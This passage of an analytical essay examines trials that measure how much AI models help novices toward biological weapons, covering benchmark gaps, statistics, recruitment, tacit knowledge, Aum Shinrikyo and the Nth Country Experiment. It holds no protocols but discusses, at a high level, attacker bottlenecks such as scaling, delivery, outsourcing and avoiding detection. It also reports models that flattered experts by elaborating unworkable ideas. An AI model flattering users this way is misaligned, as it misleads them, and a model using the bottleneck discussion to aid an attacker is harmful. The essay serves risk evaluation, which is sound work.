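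They go further and recommend giving up formal hypothesis tests in favour of detailed descriptions of how people use AI. A trial with ten participants would lose little by doing this, and a good description can show what to study next, but it can't replace the comparison between groups.

### Why did the laboratory and the benchmarks disagree?

Active Site chose its models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks. According to METR, one of them, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices using models from the same period had a success rate about 3.5 times that of their control group. The study reported them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the estimated ratio of success rates for a typical task was 1.42, and a ratio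 above 2.62 looked unlikely.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations and say both may be true. One is that benchmarks overstate how much a model helps a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language, and a novice often can't recognise a bad answer or ask a better follow-up question, as an expert using the model could. Some laboratory skills, such as recognising healthy cells by sight, may also be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. The other explanation is that the models could have given more help, but the participants did not know how to elicit it.

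Participants' opinions fit the view that benchmarks overstate how much AI helps. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the difficulty of the work alone doesn't explain the change. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. These opinions may be wrong, though, since the programmers in METR's trial believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

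YouTube may also explain part of the gap, because a model's answers could be as accurate as its benchmark scores suggest and still add little where a good video already exists. The control group could use YouTube too, and ordinary tools evidently worked quite well for cell culture. More than half of the control group succeeded at this task, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. By contrast, Zhang's control group scored about 5% on questions whose answers were hard to find online.

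The evidence is mixed on how fully participants drew on the models' abilities. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though they could have shown a model photographs of their cells or equipment. Some participants hardly used AI. Zhang's novices often scored lower than the models did alone. METR adds that other people may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial run soon after its release could underestimate how much it will eventually help people.

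Participants who used AI more or uploaded more images did no better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that more AI use brings more success, and suggest that skill in asking questions may matter more than the number asked. The comparison is weak because the researchers randomly assigned access to AI, not the amount of use. People who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking.

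AI seems to have helped with cell culture, which depends heavily on technique and visual judgement. But the AI group did slightly worse than the control group in the cloning task, where a large part of the difficulty is working out on a computer which pieces of DNA to join. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI failed because it can't teach manual skill.

### Wrong advice

Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and summarized their findings in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026). They looked closely at the cloning task, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method before starting work at the bench. Those choices require no manual skill, so a language model ought to help with them.

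Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, and in the original analysis the team recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have had the right plan but lacked the practical skill to carry it out.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, both right and wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which ones people had used in their last attempt.

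| AI group in the cloning task | Participants |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and did not complete the task, 31 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method in their last attempt, which could not have succeeded however skilled they were at the bench. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original coding would have implied a success rate at the bench of 21% (12 of 56).

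Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models often gave incorrect advice, and conclude that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, had told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The trial's data support this, since people with AI submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than the control group but did not get it right any more often.

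This supports a version of the view that benchmarks overstate the help. Active Site had picked its models partly for their scores on a benchmark of cloning problems, yet the models gave poor advice on a cloning problem in the laboratory. The transcripts also support the elicitation explanation, because the 2025 models handled badly written prompts much worse than later ones did. A mistake can occur when a novice leaves out an important detail and the model answers anyway. To separate the two causes, researchers could give the same model the same problem twice, once in the participant's words and once in an expert's. If only the expert's version gets the right answer, the model had the knowledge but the novice's prompt failed to elicit it.

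Rodriguez and colleagues accept that 41% is an upper estimate. The participants who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work, in which case the others would have done worse even with a correct plan. The count uses each person's last attempt, so it could misclassify someone who started with the right pieces and later switched to the wrong ones.

These counts also cover only the AI group, so they are better evidence of why people failed than of why uplift was low. To explain the low uplift, we would need the same counts for the control group, where 14 of 76 people completed the task. If the control group chose the wrong pieces just as often, the models failed to remove an obstacle that everyone faced, but if it chose them less often, the models made things worse. Hong and colleagues found that the groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but under the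 lenient definition of "correct" that the notebooks later showed to be misleading.

SecureBio has some stake in the answer because it developed the Virology Capabilities Test, one of the benchmarks whose meaning the trial had put in doubt. Some SecureBio and RAND staff also helped with the trial. The notebook counts don't depend much on anyone's sympathies, because it is fairly easy to tell which pieces a participant used. Deciding how much of the failure to blame on the models takes more judgement, particularly when a participant had conflicting advice or ignored a correct answer.

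### What newer models might change

If the model errors found in the transcript analysis held people back, a model that doesn't make them should help more. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these errors and handle poor prompts better, so future trials could find greater uplift. In November 2026 they still described trials with more advanced models as future work, and Active Site's results are for models from mid-2025.

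The cloning figures give a rough idea of how much could change. If all 60 people who requested materials had ended up with the right pieces and method, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group would have completed the task. That is 32%, compared with 18% of the control group, a ratio of about 1.8. This estimate is generous because it assumes that the people who were misled were as skilled at lab work as the others. It also covers only one task, and choosing the right DNA would not by itself have helped anyone keep cells alive.

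Some developers have tried to make benchmarks closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. It argues that existing benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results. OpenAI, which relies on such tests, thus concedes that part of the gap comes from the choice of questions. A new benchmark may reduce this problem, but it still tests the model without a novice using it.

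*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the start-up Gamow Labs unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, uses 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. Each AI agent saw the evidence available at the time and had to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the scoring criteria, which were based on what the laboratory actually decided. A different step might sometimes have been just as good, so the scores could be too low. The set of tasks is also small, and each agent tried each task only once.

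Reilly and colleagues found that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge but didn't apply it unprompted, which is evidence of poor elicitation even with no novice involved. An experienced biologist could supply such a hint, but a novice with a failed experiment probably couldn't, so these models might help trained people more than they help the beginners Active Site recruited.

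A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Working scientists can recognise bad advice more easily than novices can, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the whole gap between benchmarks and laboratory results. Some of the gap may come from the physical work itself, which takes time and goes wrong for reasons that nobody has described to the AI.

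## Can small groups of volunteers stand in for attackers?

Researchers can't recruit real attackers for uplift trials, so the participants, usually students, professionals or specialists, are a proxy too. Paskov and colleagues note that these recruits' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries. Seven of the 16 trials they discussed with experts were at least partly about the worst an attacker could do with AI.

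### Who takes part

Active Site found its participants around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. According to Hong and colleagues, 81% were undergraduates. Half came from the biological sciences, about a third from other scientific or technical fields, and the rest from the humanities or elsewhere.

All 100 participants in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial were American citizens or permanent residents, passed a criminal background check and signed a non-disclosure agreement. Responsible researchers need this kind of screening, but it excludes some of the people who would most resemble an attacker.

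| | Volunteers in published trials | Attackers in the threat models |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Usually pay | A wish to cause mass harm |
| Time | From 5 hours to 156 hours | Months or years |
| Persistence | 25 of Active Site's 153 left early or missed too many sessions | Anyone who gives up is no longer a threat |
| Money and materials | Supplied by the researchers | Whatever the attacker can raise |
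| Teamwork | Mostly alone, in threes at RAND | Alone or in groups |
| Training in biology | Beginners in laboratory trials, some experts in written ones | Anything from none to a professional career |
| Skill with AI | Whatever they had, plus a few hours' instruction | Could practise for months |

These differences don't all affect the result in the same direction. A determined attacker would work harder than a student on hourly pay, with or without AI. AI would add less for him than for the student if his determination led him to good textbooks and videos, and more if it led him to keep questioning a model until he got a usable answer.

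Making a trial more realistic can make it less precise. OpenAI studied people working alone because individuals have carried out biological attacks and can be hard to identify, but it acknowledged that groups were responsible for some past attacks. RAND used teams, but each team wrote one plan, so its main experiment had only 12 results to compare.

Paskov and colleagues classify recruitment, like pathway coverage, as a problem that standard remedies can largely handle. This classification fits one of their other examples, in which an expert studied law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. A larger budget would solve that problem, but researchers could not recruit attackers however much they spent.

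### Skill with AI

An expert at an AI company told Paskov's team, "I think you will not see much uplift", referring to complete novices who had never used generative AI. The same people might succeed after six months of learning about the tools. A trial with beginners could therefore underestimate how much the model would help an attacker who had practised with it.

The interviewees suggested that researchers could select participants by their measured skill with AI, balance the groups for skill, train everyone beforehand, or adjust for skill in the analysis. Balancing and adjusting help when one group happens to contain better users of AI, which is quite likely in a small trial. But only selection and training can show what more skilled users would achieve, because the other two methods don't change how skilled the participants are.

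Both Active Site and OpenAI trained their participants. Active Site's four-hour course covered prompting, image tools and false answers, using general examples unrelated to the tasks. Model use in the AI group still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (roughly a million words) over the eight weeks. In OpenAI's trial, some people who had GPT-4 never used it. OpenAI rightly kept them in the AI group, because removing them would have undone the random assignment. But this means the trial measured the effect of offering people the model. If a fifth of the group ignored it, a 10-point gain among those who used it would appear as an 8-point gain across the whole group.

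OpenAI argued that participants who dismiss AI as a tool are arguably realistic, since attackers may dismiss it too. That is a fair defence when estimating what happens if a company releases a model to everybody, but it is less convincing when estimating how much the model could help someone who uses it well. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, partly because people will get better at using AI.

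Neither trial found that prior experience with AI made a difference. About half of OpenAI's students used language models every day and very few of its experts did, but experience had no visible effect on accuracy. At Active Site, the effect of AI on cell culture did not vary significantly with prior experience (*P* = 0.12). These results are weak evidence that experience doesn't matter, because a trial needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between two equal-sized subgroups as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Everyday use of a chatbot also differs from six months' practice in using one for laboratory work.

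### People with some training

Active Site also tested whether the effect of AI help varied with biology experience, and found no sign that it did. But 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point experience scale, so the analysis compared beginners with slightly more experienced ones. It doesn't show how much AI would help a laboratory technician or a doctoral student.

Trained people might gain more from AI because they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, or less because they already know much of the information a model would give them. In OpenAI's trial, the experts gained more than the students, but only the experts had the version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two groups.

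To see what a novice trial can miss, suppose that 1,000 people try to make a weapon and 100 of them have some relevant training.

| | People | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 9 (1%) | 18 (2%) |
| Some training | 100 | 20 (20%) | 50 (50%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 29 | 68 |

A perfect trial with novices would show that AI doubles their success rate. That effect accounts for nine of the 39 additional successes. The other 30 come from trained people, whom the trial would not include. Trained people would matter less if most of them could already succeed without help. If 90 of the 100 could, AI could add at most ten successes in that group.

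The case for studying novices is that there are so many of them that even a small improvement in their chances could add up. But some of the best-known biological attackers had training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with advanced scientific education. The FBI concluded that a senior researcher at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Trained people may also benefit first as models improve, because they need less help. If so, a trial with novices would give a late warning.

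Experts have taken part in written trials, but Active Site and Los Alamos both recruited beginners for their laboratory work. One reason is cost. OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh. At that rate, pay alone for 153 people working Active Site's 156 hours each would cost about $2.4 million, if that many experts were available. Another reason is security. OpenAI had its experts work under supervision at a guarded site, without their phones.

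Experts also differ from each other much more than beginners do, which makes it harder to see the effect of AI. Researchers could reduce this problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, and comparing the two results. METR did something close to this with programmers. In biology, this design would require pairs of tasks that are equally difficult but different enough that doing the first doesn't teach people how to do the second.

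### Averages and rare individuals

Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish the average improvement for typical users from the worst-case uplift for determined attackers. Uplift trials estimate averages, but one unusually capable person could be enough to carry out an attack.

Suppose that one novice in 100 is exceptionally able and could turn AI's help into success where the others would fail. The chance that a group of 77 people, the size of Active Site's AI group, contains nobody like this is

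0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46

So nearly half of all such trials would have no exceptional novice in the AI group to observe. The group would need 299 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one, or almost 3,000 if exceptional novices were one in 1,000.

A trial could include such a person without anyone noticing the effect. One more success among 77 people raises the success rate by 1.3 percentage points, which is too small a difference to distinguish from luck. If AI raised the success rate from 6% to 7% by helping only the exceptional 1%, a trial would need roughly 9,500 people in each group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting the increase.

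Averages still matter, because the expected number of successful attackers is the number who try multiplied by their average success rate. But that average has to come from people who would choose to try. The students' average is far too low if exceptional people are one in 100 among students but one in ten among would-be attackers, and too high if attackers are mostly less capable than students. A trial with students can't show which is true.

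### What could 153 people show?

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if there is one. When Active Site planned its trial, it assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Under those assumptions, about 75 people in each group would give 90% power. The team recruited enough people, but the tasks were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested, and only about 6% of participants completed them.

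Low success rates reduce power because so few people determine the result. The table shows the effects the trial could have detected at the control group's actual success rate. The odds ratios and their power come from Hong and colleagues, and the success rates with AI follow from the odds ratios.

| Assumed effect of AI | Success without AI | Success with AI | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
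| As planned | 18.8% | 40.4% | 90% |
| Odds ratio of 3 | 6.6% | about 17% | 73% |
| Odds ratio of 2 | 6.6% | about 12% | 36% |

If AI had almost doubled the number of novices who finished, the trial would have missed it nearly two times out of three. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence against an effect of that size.

The confidence interval for the main risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with AI tripling completions among similar people doing the same tasks with mid-2025 models, but they are compatible with AI either doubling completions or halving them.

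Four of the 77 people in the AI group finished the core tasks, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 13% for the success rate. So a fifth of such novices would probably not finish these tasks with AI in eight weeks. But a rate of 10% would fit the data, and at that rate many people would succeed if a large number tried.

Smaller trials can rule out much less. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine published evaluations of harmful uplift, most of them biological or chemical. The groups were as small as eight people, and developers did not publish a sample size for four of the evaluations. The list gives a statistically significant uplift of 2.1 for the Claude 3.7 Sonnet planning trial. When Anthropic included the same model in its Claude 4 trial a few months later, the figure was 1.5 and not significant. The design may have changed, but chance alone could easily produce such a difference in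 groups this small.

### The dispute over OpenAI's result

The best-known argument about statistical significance in these trials concerns OpenAI's GPT-4 study. OpenAI compared people with and without the model on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 92%.

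To guard against false alarms, OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the threshold fell to 0.1%, and none of the differences was significant at that level. OpenAI noted in a footnote that if it had assessed only total accuracy, with no correction, the difference would have been significant.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that the correction was unnecessary. He said statisticians use it to restrain researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one works, whereas OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that the model makes people more accurate, and the simplest test of it was significant. He thought OpenAI had underreported a risk, probably by accident. He added that no study can prove the absence of an effect, especially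 one with only 25 people in each group, and that one malicious expert who got past the difficulties would be enough to cause harm.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a direct reply, but it had already conceded much of this in its report. It said the study could detect only very large effects, and that missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm. It also reported that a second kind of statistical test, which makes fewer assumptions about how scores are distributed, gave the same results after correction.

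Marcus is right that a single main question needs no correction for 50 comparisons, but some of his own figures are weaker. He pointed out that on each of the five tasks, more experts reached the threshold of 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and he compared this to tossing a coin five times and getting all tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the five results are not independent like coin tosses, because the same 50 experts did every task. If the more skilled experts happened to be in the GPT-4 group, that group would tend to lead on all five.

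Marcus also observed that four of 25 experts reached the threshold on one task with GPT-4, compared with one of 25 without it, and read this as a fourfold increase. If GPT-4 made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would occur about 17% of the time. He also chose this task after seeing the results for all five, which is the practice the correction is meant to guard against.

OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by publicly naming total accuracy as its main outcome before the trial began. The report mentions no such plan, so readers can't know which test OpenAI would have chosen before it saw the data. Marcus called for a larger group of experts and one preregistered test. Even such a trial would settle only whether GPT-4 improved the written answers.

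### Better statistics and their price

Vaccaro and colleagues want these trials to reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science, which mainly guards against false alarms. They make four proposals:

- Plan for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety.
- Report results both with and without corrections for multiple comparisons, along with effect sizes and confidence intervals.
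- Use equivalence tests before claiming that a model makes no important difference.
- Register the design in advance, in a secure archive run by a national AI safety institute and with independent review of the methods.

In an equivalence test, researchers first state the range of effects they consider too small to matter, then test whether the data rule out effects outside that range. A small, noisy trial will usually fail this test, even though such a trial is the easiest way to get a reassuring null result under the usual approach.

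Choosing the range of effects that count as unimportant needs as much care as the test itself. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of an effect that would matter. By that standard, Active Site's trial was large enough, although Active Site calls it underpowered. At a control rate of 6.6%, roughly 50 people in each group would give 95% power to detect a fivefold increase. The trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62 also fits within a range from one fifth to five, so the result would count as evidence that AI made no important difference. It would not count as such evidence if the range ran only from a half to two.

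A threshold of fivefold uplift seems too lenient when the outcome is a weapon, since doubling the success rate would double the expected number of successful attackers. A trial of written plans also cannot reach that threshold if the control group averages more than 20 marks out of 100, because the treatment group would have to average more than 100.

Stricter standards require much larger trials. A trial with 95% power to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would need roughly 450 people in each group, about six times as many as Active Site had. Together, they would spend around 140,000 hours in the laboratory over eight weeks. If only 1% of people could do the task without AI, the trial would need more than 3,000 in each group. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that large trials can take months, while new models appear much faster.

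Larger or repeated trials on dangerous subjects also spread dangerous knowledge. OpenAI deliberately kept its trial small because every participant learns something about biological threats. After a planning trial with 900 participants, 900 people would have spent hours or days working out part of an attack. Using harmless laboratory tasks reduces this problem, but it also makes the trial less like what it is supposed to measure.

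### Precision and resemblance

More participants would narrow the confidence interval around the effect on volunteers, but wouldn't make the volunteers more like attackers or the task more like making a weapon.

Suppose that 6.6% of student volunteers succeed without AI, and that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.3 among students and by 3 among attackers. With 76 students in each group, a typical confidence interval for the students' multiplier would run from about 0.4 to 4, which is too wide to be of much use but includes the attackers' multiplier of 3. With 7,600 students in each group, the interval would run from about 1.2 to 1.5. That would be right for students but would exclude 3, so anyone who applied the larger trial's result to attackers would be much more confident in a wrong answer.

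To learn whether the choice of participants matters, researchers would have to vary it. They could pay people for success instead of attendance, give some of them months of practice with AI, or recruit technicians alongside undergraduates, and see whether the risk ratio changes. Each comparison would need its own large groups, so spending money to make participants more like attackers would leave less for estimating the risk ratio precisely.

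Another option is to recruit people who are more capable than most attackers. If well-paid technicians who had practised with a model for months still couldn't do a necessary task, less capable attackers probably couldn't either. This reasoning works for the success rate but not for uplift. Capable people may manage the task without AI, so the model may add little to their performance even if it could make a large difference to less capable people.

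## Which parts of making a weapon do the trials leave out?

However capable the volunteers are, they attempt only the part of the work that researchers give them. Peppin and colleagues describe a "biorisk chain" that runs from a malicious intention, through a biological idea and the data it requires, to a live agent that is grown, tested and dispersed. Historians of weapons programmes would add non-scientific work, such as running a team and keeping it secret. The table groups all this into six stages.

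| Stage | Written plans | Test questions | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent and organisation | The scenario supplies the intent | No | No |
| Acquisition of materials, equipment and premises | On paper | Little, if at all | Researchers supply nearly everything |
| Production | On paper | Questions about related science | By hand, with harmless materials |
| Scaling up | On paper, in some trials | No | No |
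| Delivery | On paper, in some trials | No | No |
| Avoiding detection | On paper at most | Little, if at all | No |

Only the laboratory trials have people do any of the work of making a weapon, and they cover a single stage. According to Hindustan Times, no study has assessed whether AI could help someone sustain production long enough to make a weapon at scale. No published experiment has shown whether AI helps people make real pathogens, which may need different handling from harmless substitutes.

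Every trial leaves out intent, because the researchers tell volunteers what to attempt. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for an attack. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological sciences every year. Yet attacks remain extremely rare, so most people who could try evidently don't want to. An uplift trial measures how AI changes the chance of success for those who try, so it would miss any effect on how many people try.

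### Tacit knowledge and organisation

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, has argued for years that the stages the trials leave out decide whether a weapons programme succeeds. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the old American and Soviet programmes. In the podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, from Hear This Idea, she recalls American veterans telling her they had needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough to use them as weapons. A Soviet institute that opened in the 1970s with leading virologists on its staff needed about five years, even with experienced weapons scientists training them.

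She thinks the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, and one of her examples comes from laser physics. Soviet physicists reported such high measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western physicists suspected them of making the figures up. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a Russian visitor showed a British laboratory the method. He hung the sapphire from a thread greased with oil from human skin, where Western laboratories used animal grease. The British physicists then needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results. A chatbot could have passed on the tip about the thread if anyone had written it down, but the physicists would still have had to practise.

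Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (*Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*) applies this argument to AI. The "de-skilling" narrative is the claim that new technology lets untrained people do what used to require experts. She writes that people have made this claim about one innovation after another since the 1980s, including gene editing and now AI. In her view, assessments that make this claim treat access to instructions as a proxy for skill and usually cover only the first stage of development.

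Her main counterexample is the Soviet anthrax weapon. A factory in Kazakhstan received detailed protocols and samples from the Russian institute that had designed the weapon, but its staff still took five years to produce it. They couldn't fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three more years, and the result still differed from the original.

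Some of the knowledge needed to make a weapon is spread across a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Active Site's participants worked alone on separate tasks, so that trial could not show whether AI helps a team build such knowledge or how well it helps people fit the stages together. Each stage calls for different skills, and a mistake at one can ruin the next. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, both superpowers at times had contamination problems that they could not overcome.

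Secrecy also makes it harder for people in a weapons programme to learn from each other. They learn by working side by side, but a group that fears discovery keeps its members apart and tells each of them as little as possible. The article *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) found that problems of knowledge and organisation hold back small state and terrorist programmes as they do large ones, and that secrecy makes these problems worse.

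Much of this is evidence that weapons are hard to make, not that AI adds little. In the example of the 1,000 attackers, later obstacles stopped people equally often with and without AI, so the ratio didn't change. Uplift would be smaller than the trial suggests only if AI was less useful at those stages, or if the people it had helped earlier did worse there.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI is less useful at those stages. She says that even error-free instructions are only explicit knowledge, which can't give a beginner laboratory skill. But the programmes she studied all ended before chatbots existed, so they show where people struggled but not how much an AI system would have helped.

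The barriers did not stop the Soviet Union either. It went on to make anthrax by the hundreds of tons, as Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) note in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a discussion of her 2014 book, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*. A state can spend decades learning, which a small group probably can't.

In the podcast, she describes asking a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then had him go through the process from beginning to end. At each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would need to know, and by the end he had changed his mind. American veterans did the same. Listing the obstacles makes almost any project look harder, so his second answer may be no more accurate than his first. But experts who grade a written plan could underestimate the difficulty, as he may have at first, if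 they don't think through how each step would go.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known non-state group. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, asks why the programme failed despite impressive resources and dedicated personnel. Scholars have given several answers.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult Aum Shinrikyo, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe (quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). According to Egert's review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the cult also lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

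Others put more blame on the people in charge. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* attributes the failure of those projects to unchecked fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* argues that the cult's struggles with biological weapons came as much from bungling as from the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept.

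AI would have affected each of these problems differently. If the members lacked hands-on laboratory skill, the laboratory trials are a reasonable guide to how much a chatbot would have helped. If they lost know-how in the move, an AI assistant that kept good records of their work might have preserved some of it. No trial has measured this help, because participants stay in one place and nobody replaces them halfway through.

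Whether AI would have helped with the leadership problem depends on how frankly it criticized bad ideas. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's evaluators found that the company's models often encouraged and elaborated on experts' unworkable ideas instead of suggesting alternatives. An assistant that did this could have encouraged the cult's fantasies and wasted more of its time, though a blunter one might have told the leader what his followers were afraid to say. Volunteers in a trial have no leader to please, so the trials can't show which is more likely.

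Bleek concludes in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Efforts* that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult. An eight-week trial counts a participant who is close to succeeding on the last day as a failure, but a group like Aum would have carried on. AI might have shortened the time it needed, or only kept it hopeful.

All of these explanations fit the record, and we can't tell from one failed programme how much each mattered. We also can't infer from Aum's failure that a better-run group would fail.

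### Help that the trials don't score

The trials could also be missing the stages where AI helps most. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of developing a biological weapon is less well understood than the laboratory side, which most evaluations test. Planning, buying supplies and coordinating people mostly involve reading, writing and keeping track of details, which chatbots and AI agents already do well in some fields. Hailey Wingo, a researcher at a London organisation that works on arms treaty verification, thinks AI's help in planning an attack could be a bigger near-term risk than its help in designing a weapon.

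The Aum cult made a nerve agent and killed 14 people with it in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, according to Transformer. The article's sources think the attack could have killed many more if the cult had worked out how to release the agent effectively. A trial that tested only production would have missed any help AI could have given with delivery.

Scientists can now order DNA to specification instead of making it themselves, and a group that can pay someone else to do a step no longer needs the skill to do it. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that secret programmes often get equipment and materials from different suppliers that don't work well together, which creates new problems for an inexperienced team. A group that outsources therefore needs less laboratory skill but more organising skill, and AI may be more useful for organising.

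Even readers who admire Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book question whether its argument will hold for future biotechnology. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked whether it still held given a new gene-editing method that appeared as the book was being finished. Eden proposed asking exactly when tacit knowledge matters in using such a tool and what the tool makes unnecessary. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2014)*, a sympathetic summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects the book's optimism that future biotechnology won't drastically erode the barriers. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects AI agents to run specialised biological software for their users and explain the results in plain language. If they do, people without training could use tools that now require it.

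The Active Site trial gives some evidence that novices can sometimes do a task even when experts call the skill tacit. In the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of biologists who can recognise when their cells "look happy" but can't explain how. Yet more than half of Active Site's control group succeeded at cell culture, apparently with help from videos instead of a mentor. This suggests that the barrier was lower than expected even without AI. Ouagrham-Gormley could fairly answer that keeping cells alive in a well-equipped laboratory is very different from running a weapons programme.

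### Earlier tests by doing

In 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs nuclear weapons, tried to measure how hard it is to make one. It asked two young physicists with no weapons experience to design a "credible" bomb from published sources, and a third joined them the following year. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment because it was testing what some unspecified further country could do.

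The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records. The physicists had unclassified computer support and were supposed to avoid all secret information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that no one's facial expression could reveal that they were on the right track. Few uplift trials have guarded against unintended help so carefully.

The experiment took three years instead of the planned one. It ended in 1967 with a "hypothetical test", and nobody built anything. A State Department notice called the design workable. David Dobson, one of the physicists, recalled decades later that a senior weapons designer had told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

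The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the experiment proved as much as people claim. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he points out that censors removed most of the laboratory's evaluation from the public version of the report. In the fragments that remain, the reviewers' calculations disagree with the physicists', and the reviewers consider the physicists' confidence in their design unwarranted. We can't tell from the public record whether the bomb would have worked.

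Livermore's reviewers had computer programs and experience that drew on real nuclear tests, but experts who grade a plan for a biological attack have nothing comparable. If it is still unclear whether the Livermore design was any good, we should not expect to learn much from a score about whether a biological plan would work.

Even a perfect design would have covered only part of the work of making a bomb. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had the facilities to build one. By the report's estimate, a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff.

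The participants were also unusual. James Frank, the experiment's editor, placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and said that not just any three physicists could have done it. They chose the harder of two basic designs partly because it was more interesting, and the reviewers said that a government might care more about quick results. The experiment may show what three very able people could do with the open literature, but without a control group it can't show how much the literature added to what they already knew.

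In the late 1990s, Pentagon experts assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercially available materials and ran it with harmless substitutes, according to *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) in the *New York Times*. Officials said the project, called Bacchus, had demonstrated how easily a terrorist or hostile state could build such a plant. AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001) reports that the project aimed to find out how difficult and expensive the factory would be to build, and whether outsiders could detect it.

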